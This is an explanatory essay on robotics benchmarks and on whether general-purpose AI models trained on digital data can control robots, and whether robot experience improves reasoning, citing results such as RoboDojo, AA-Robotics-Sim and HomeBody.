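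Rankings often stop too early to show a trend. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that few benchmarks keep adding policies, and that even PolaRiS, which predicts physical performance well, includes only the policies its developers chose at the start. Hardware changes are another problem. OpenAI's block-turning policy did much worse on updated equipment, even though the policy was unchanged. To measure progress, a group could run the same broad set of tasks every year, retest an old policy beside the new ones, and, as PhAIL does for its one task, compare them all with people.

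## Whether ability carries over between digital and physical tasks

GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulated ranking, which surprised roboticists because OpenAI promotes Astra mainly as a model that operates computers. Results like this suggest that ability gained from digital training can carry over to robots. The larger claim about embodied RL depends on the reverse, that practice with a robot would make an AI better at mathematics, science or planning, and there is much less evidence for that.

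### From planner to policy

At first, language models helped robots only with planning. In SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022, a language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software turned each step into movements. The model's general knowledge helped it recognize, for example, that a placemat makes a poor rag. But producing the movements turned out to be the bigger obstacle, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains.

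RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), used one network for both digital and physical tasks. In 2023, Google researchers took a model trained on web data, trained it further on about 130,000 robot demonstrations, and tested it on skills that depend on understanding symbols, reasoning and recognising people. The project's page, *RT2*, reports that RT-2 did about three times as well on these skills as earlier systems, including its predecessor RT-1. In a blind comparison of how well the robots generalised, it did about twice as well. Part of the difference may be due to size, since RT-1 was a far smaller network. Still, the results were early evidence that knowledge from the web can carry over to robots.

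The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second. Developers therefore made later VLAs smaller. π0, for example, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. Shrinking VLAs made them faster, but they lost some of the general ability that larger language models have. The largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions. Letting a model like Astra control the robot directly keeps more of that general ability but is slower.

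### The jump in 2026

A year before Astra, general-purpose models struggled even when a robot needed almost no dexterity. Jacobs, in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*, describes Butter-Bench, a physical test in which models directed a robot vacuum around an office. The models could give only broad commands, such as "rotate" or "go to these coordinates". One model kept turning the robot on the spot. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people completed 95 per cent. It beat Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had designed for robotics, so specialising in robots did not help much at this level.

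In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of language models at several levels of control. At the lowest level, a model set the force of each motor directly. At higher levels, it wrote a control program, trained a controller by RL, or steered a pretrained policy. Claude could program a four-legged robot to walk slowly through a maze. But when general-purpose models controlled a simulated arm directly on LIBERO, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, succeeded in 86 per cent. MolmoAct had probably trained on LIBERO's own tasks, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

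Robocurve tests models on physical arms, and one of its tasks is to put a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time, according to Understanding Robots. Astra did much better two months later. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that Astra fully succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, and Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, in 8 of 20. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere between about 75 and nearly 100 per cent, but its lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be luck. On a harder task, Astra succeeded only twice in 20 attempts.

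Astra's RoboDojo results were just as uneven. Understanding Robots found that it did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones. The best specialised policies showed the opposite pattern. Astra came first because enough of the 42 simulated tasks needed knowledge, and adding a few precise tasks could have put another model ahead. RoboDojo now ranks agents such as Astra separately from VLAs.

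According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reported a RoboDojo success rate of 64.9 per cent at its highest effort setting. The score counts full successes, probably on the simulated tasks. If so, Fable 5.2 is much closer to the expert teleoperators' 76.0 per cent than to the 8.8 per cent of July's best specialised policy. The figure is Anthropic's own, so an independent test would be valuable, especially on physical robots.

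### Good at planning, bad at grasping

The company Artificial Analysis published a simulated test, AA-Robotics-Sim, on 25 November. Nine models controlled a virtual Unitree G1 humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The ten tasks came from homes and industry. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. It then faced rooms with a different layout and lighting. Scores are out of 100 and include partial credit. For three pairs of models, they show how much a newer version gained:

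| Model family | Earlier version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 |
| Anthropic's Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 |
| OpenAI's Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 |

The first Astra came out on 3 September, so the Astra family gained 25 points in under three months. But none of the scores measures success at a whole job. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also excelled at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it completed all ten attempts at each of these four tasks, it completed 21 of 60 at the other six.

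Most of the trouble came from grasping. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. This is a sensible way to compensate for a weak grip, but it wouldn't work for a sock. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the testers had told them it was fragile.

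Longer tasks were harder still. Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark released on 28 November, tests whole workflows such as preparing a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that in one version, models controlled free-floating grippers and a movable camera, without the limits of a robot's body. Fable 5.2 finished five of 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, and none of the nine models finished any workflows.

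The same benchmark has 80 single tasks that start from a prepared scene, and Fable 5.2 completed 46 of them, or 57.5 per cent. If a workflow consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 57.5 per cent chance of success, the model would finish about 6 per cent of workflows, so a score of zero would not be surprising. Models may therefore do badly on workflows mainly because they are unreliable at each step, even if they can identify the right steps. The difference between the two versions suggests that the body is another difficulty, since a real arm cannot reach every position that a floating gripper can.

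Astra has also directed a physical humanoid, a Unitree G1 that researchers at Stanford and Caltech put in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to Berliner Zeitung, Astra chose where to look while cameras and a laser scanner mapped the room. It then built a simulated copy of the kitchen, which served as its memory. When asked for medication without being told where it was, the robot searched its stored images, found the right drawer, handed over the tablets and threw away a spoiled carton. The system, called HomeBody, needed no training data from that kitchen.

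However, Astra only chose from five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, and specified where to use them. A laptop calculated the arm's movements. The robot stood still while Astra generated a response, and its finger motors overheated during long use. HomeBody is a promising demonstration, but the team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so it doesn't show how often the robot would succeed in people's homes.

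### How much the control software matters

A general-purpose model needs software that shows it camera images, gives it commands to choose from and passes those commands to the robot. Changing this software can matter as much as changing the model. In a physical test, Robocurve asked Astra to use robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The original software made the model wait for a new response after each command. The modified version let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed of the arms. Laurente-Ticong gives the results, which count full successes:

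| | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the software made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Counting the failed attempts, the cost per success fell from about $329 to $12.72. Even the better version took 80 seconds and cost $4.24 per bottle, while four minutes of human work would cost $2 at $30 an hour. But the saving came without a change of model, so today's costs are a poor guide to what this approach will cost in a few years. Robocurve developed the new tools with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so digital ability helped the robot in a second way.

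Simulated tests show a similar effect. CaP-X, a framework by researchers at NVIDIA and several American universities, tests how well models can write programs to control robots. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none of the twelve leading models matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt. Even the best failed without ready-made functions from human programmers. The models did match that reliability when they used more computation on each task, for example to check and correct their work.

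The project page *Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that an earlier system, CaP-Agent0, succeeded 68.29 per cent of the time in simulation when it could call a language model up to 66 times per attempt to revise its program, but only 24 per cent of the time without those repeated calls. In the project's own method, the model improves the program before the robot starts work, and the robot then runs the finished program without further corrections. This method reached 70.0 per cent with no human demonstrations. Because the robot doesn't have to wait for the model while it is moving, it could work quickly even if the model is slow.

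For the same reason, a score measures a model and its software together. A low score may show only that the testers gave the model awkward controls, and much of a high score may come from functions engineers wrote for it. Robocurve measured 5 per cent for Fable 5 and 95 per cent for Astra, which would be strong evidence that Astra is the better model if both used the same controls.

### Whether the ability came from digital training

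These results support the digital-first argument only if the models learned their robot skills from digital data. This is uncertain for Astra, because its training may have included some of the robot data that OpenAI collected. Understanding Robots says that many of the tasks people have shown Astra doing, from slicing cucumbers to driving a car round a car park, were almost certainly not in its training data. If so, Astra did not copy recordings of those tasks, but it may still have learned from other robot data.

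Anthropic's models are cleaner evidence. Clark (2026) quotes the company as saying that their progress in robotics did not come from a concerted effort, and that the gains "have emerged from much more general scaling". This is the company's own account, since Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, and the training data may still have included robots. But Anthropic has little obvious reason to hide a robotics programme that worked.

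The experiment behind the quotation tested programming more than dexterity. Anthropic connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a physical robot dog and gave it tasks that two human teams had attempted the previous August. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 was on average more than 37 times faster than the first team and more than 18 times faster than the second, which implies a total of about ten minutes. Much of robotics is getting software to work, and digital training evidently helps with that.

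The robots also had skills of their own. In the Artificial Analysis test, a separate controller kept the humanoid upright, and HomeBody relied on ready-made skills for grasping. A system that seems to show the success of digital training may therefore also include a walking controller trained by embodied RL. Anthropic found that language models were worst at directly controlling unstable robots, such as humanoids, which suggests that this controller is important.

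Roboticists disagree about whether the division of labour will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model could plausibly learn to both reason and act very well. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, shared Guanya Shi's doubts about slow models that cannot run on the robot. Both could be right if a large model trains or programs the small models that run on the robot.

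Specialised models are also becoming more general. In August, Generalist's GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, and it removed the paper without being told to. Generalist's Pete Florence had worried that all such generalisation came from the language model inside robot policies, but he now thinks that physical data also produces it. The day after Generalist's announcement, however, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do the same task, although it took seven minutes instead of seven seconds. Digital training can therefore also give a model the common sense to uncover the bowl, and the clear benefit of the physical data was speed.

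### From robots back to language and reasoning

If physical experience teaches something general, a model trained on robot data should improve at some tasks unrelated to robots. More often, researchers have had to work to keep it from getting worse at them. Its performance can drop because training on robot actions changes the same weights that store its other skills. Unless the training also includes text, nothing penalises the model for losing the ability to write an essay.

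Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, was an early large model trained on robot data, images and text. It wrote plans for a robot in words, and other software carried them out. Combining these data improved its planning for robots. But the smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87 per cent of its original score on tests of producing language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4 per cent. This suggests that a big enough model can learn about robots without losing much of its other abilities, but it doesn't show that learning about robots improves those abilities.

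SIMA 2's losses in coding, mathematics and science fit this pattern, but they mostly show how hard it is to add a skill to a finished model. A model trained intensively on French poetry would probably get worse at coding too, and that would not mean that learning poetry harms general ability.

In *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to limit the damage. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and improved its general abilities with supervised training and RL. They then trained a version of it to act as a service robot in a simulated museum and supermarket. The tasks had four levels of increasing difficulty, from choosing which room to search to navigating with a limited field of view. Finally, they merged the general and robot versions into one model.

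The merged model, Athena-Brain-8B, scored about as well as Qwen3-8B on general language and reasoning tests and gave much shorter answers, so it kept its general ability after the robot training. It also beat some far larger models in the simulated museum and supermarket, although those models had not been trained there. But the experiment can't show that the robot training improved its general ability, because the model also had extensive general training, with more than 2.6 million mathematics examples in the first stage alone. The simulated worlds also consisted of text, so the model received no images or force readings.

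The most encouraging evidence that practice at taking actions can improve reasoning comes from games. ViGaL, a 2025 experiment, used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on the arcade game Snake and on puzzles about rotated objects. The model's scores then rose on math problems that involve pictures, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions. It did better than some comparable models trained directly on such problems.

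Tracking a snake on a grid could plausibly help with coordinate geometry. Alternatively, the games may have taught the model no geometry, and RL may only have strengthened habits of careful reasoning that it already had. Training other models on tasks without spatial content, such as word puzzles, would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, Snake has no friction, weight or motor delay, and a computer can run millions of games. ViGaL supports Silver and Sutton's case for learning by trial and error, but it gives no particular reason to use robots.

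### What each side can infer

Supporters of digital training can fairly say that their results weaken the claim that AI needs a body. A model that can search an unfamiliar kitchen for someone's tablets has learned a lot about the physical world, probably mostly from descriptions and pictures. If human-level AI means matching people at thinking tasks, robot experience looks even less necessary. But if physical tasks count, zero out of 16 workflows is far below human level, and no one has yet shown that better digital training will teach general-purpose models physical skills such as gripping a sock.

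Supporters of physical experience can point out that models fail mainly at what people rarely write down, such as how hard to hold a dish. This is a good argument for using robot data to make better robots, but some researchers make a broader claim. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on strong language models of March 2026 failed at hard block-building tasks, where they had to form new hypotheses and test them. It suggests that the main bottleneck was exploration, both physical and mental. If that is right, practice at building might teach an agent to investigate other kinds of problems. However, those models predate the large gains of the autumn, and failing at a physical task does not show that practising it would improve the agent's other work, such as chemistry.

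Before-and-after comparisons like those for SIMA 2 cannot show whether robot experience helps with thinking, because any extra training might change the scores. A fair test would start with identical copies of a large model and train one with robot experience and another without it, using the same amount of extra computation. A third copy could practise digital games, to show whether any benefit came from having a body or just from acting. Researchers would then test all three on mathematics, science and planning problems that involve no robots.

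The effect could be small. If two copies both scored near 60 per cent on a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about four percentage points. Detecting a gain of two points would take roughly 4,600 questions. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can give different results.
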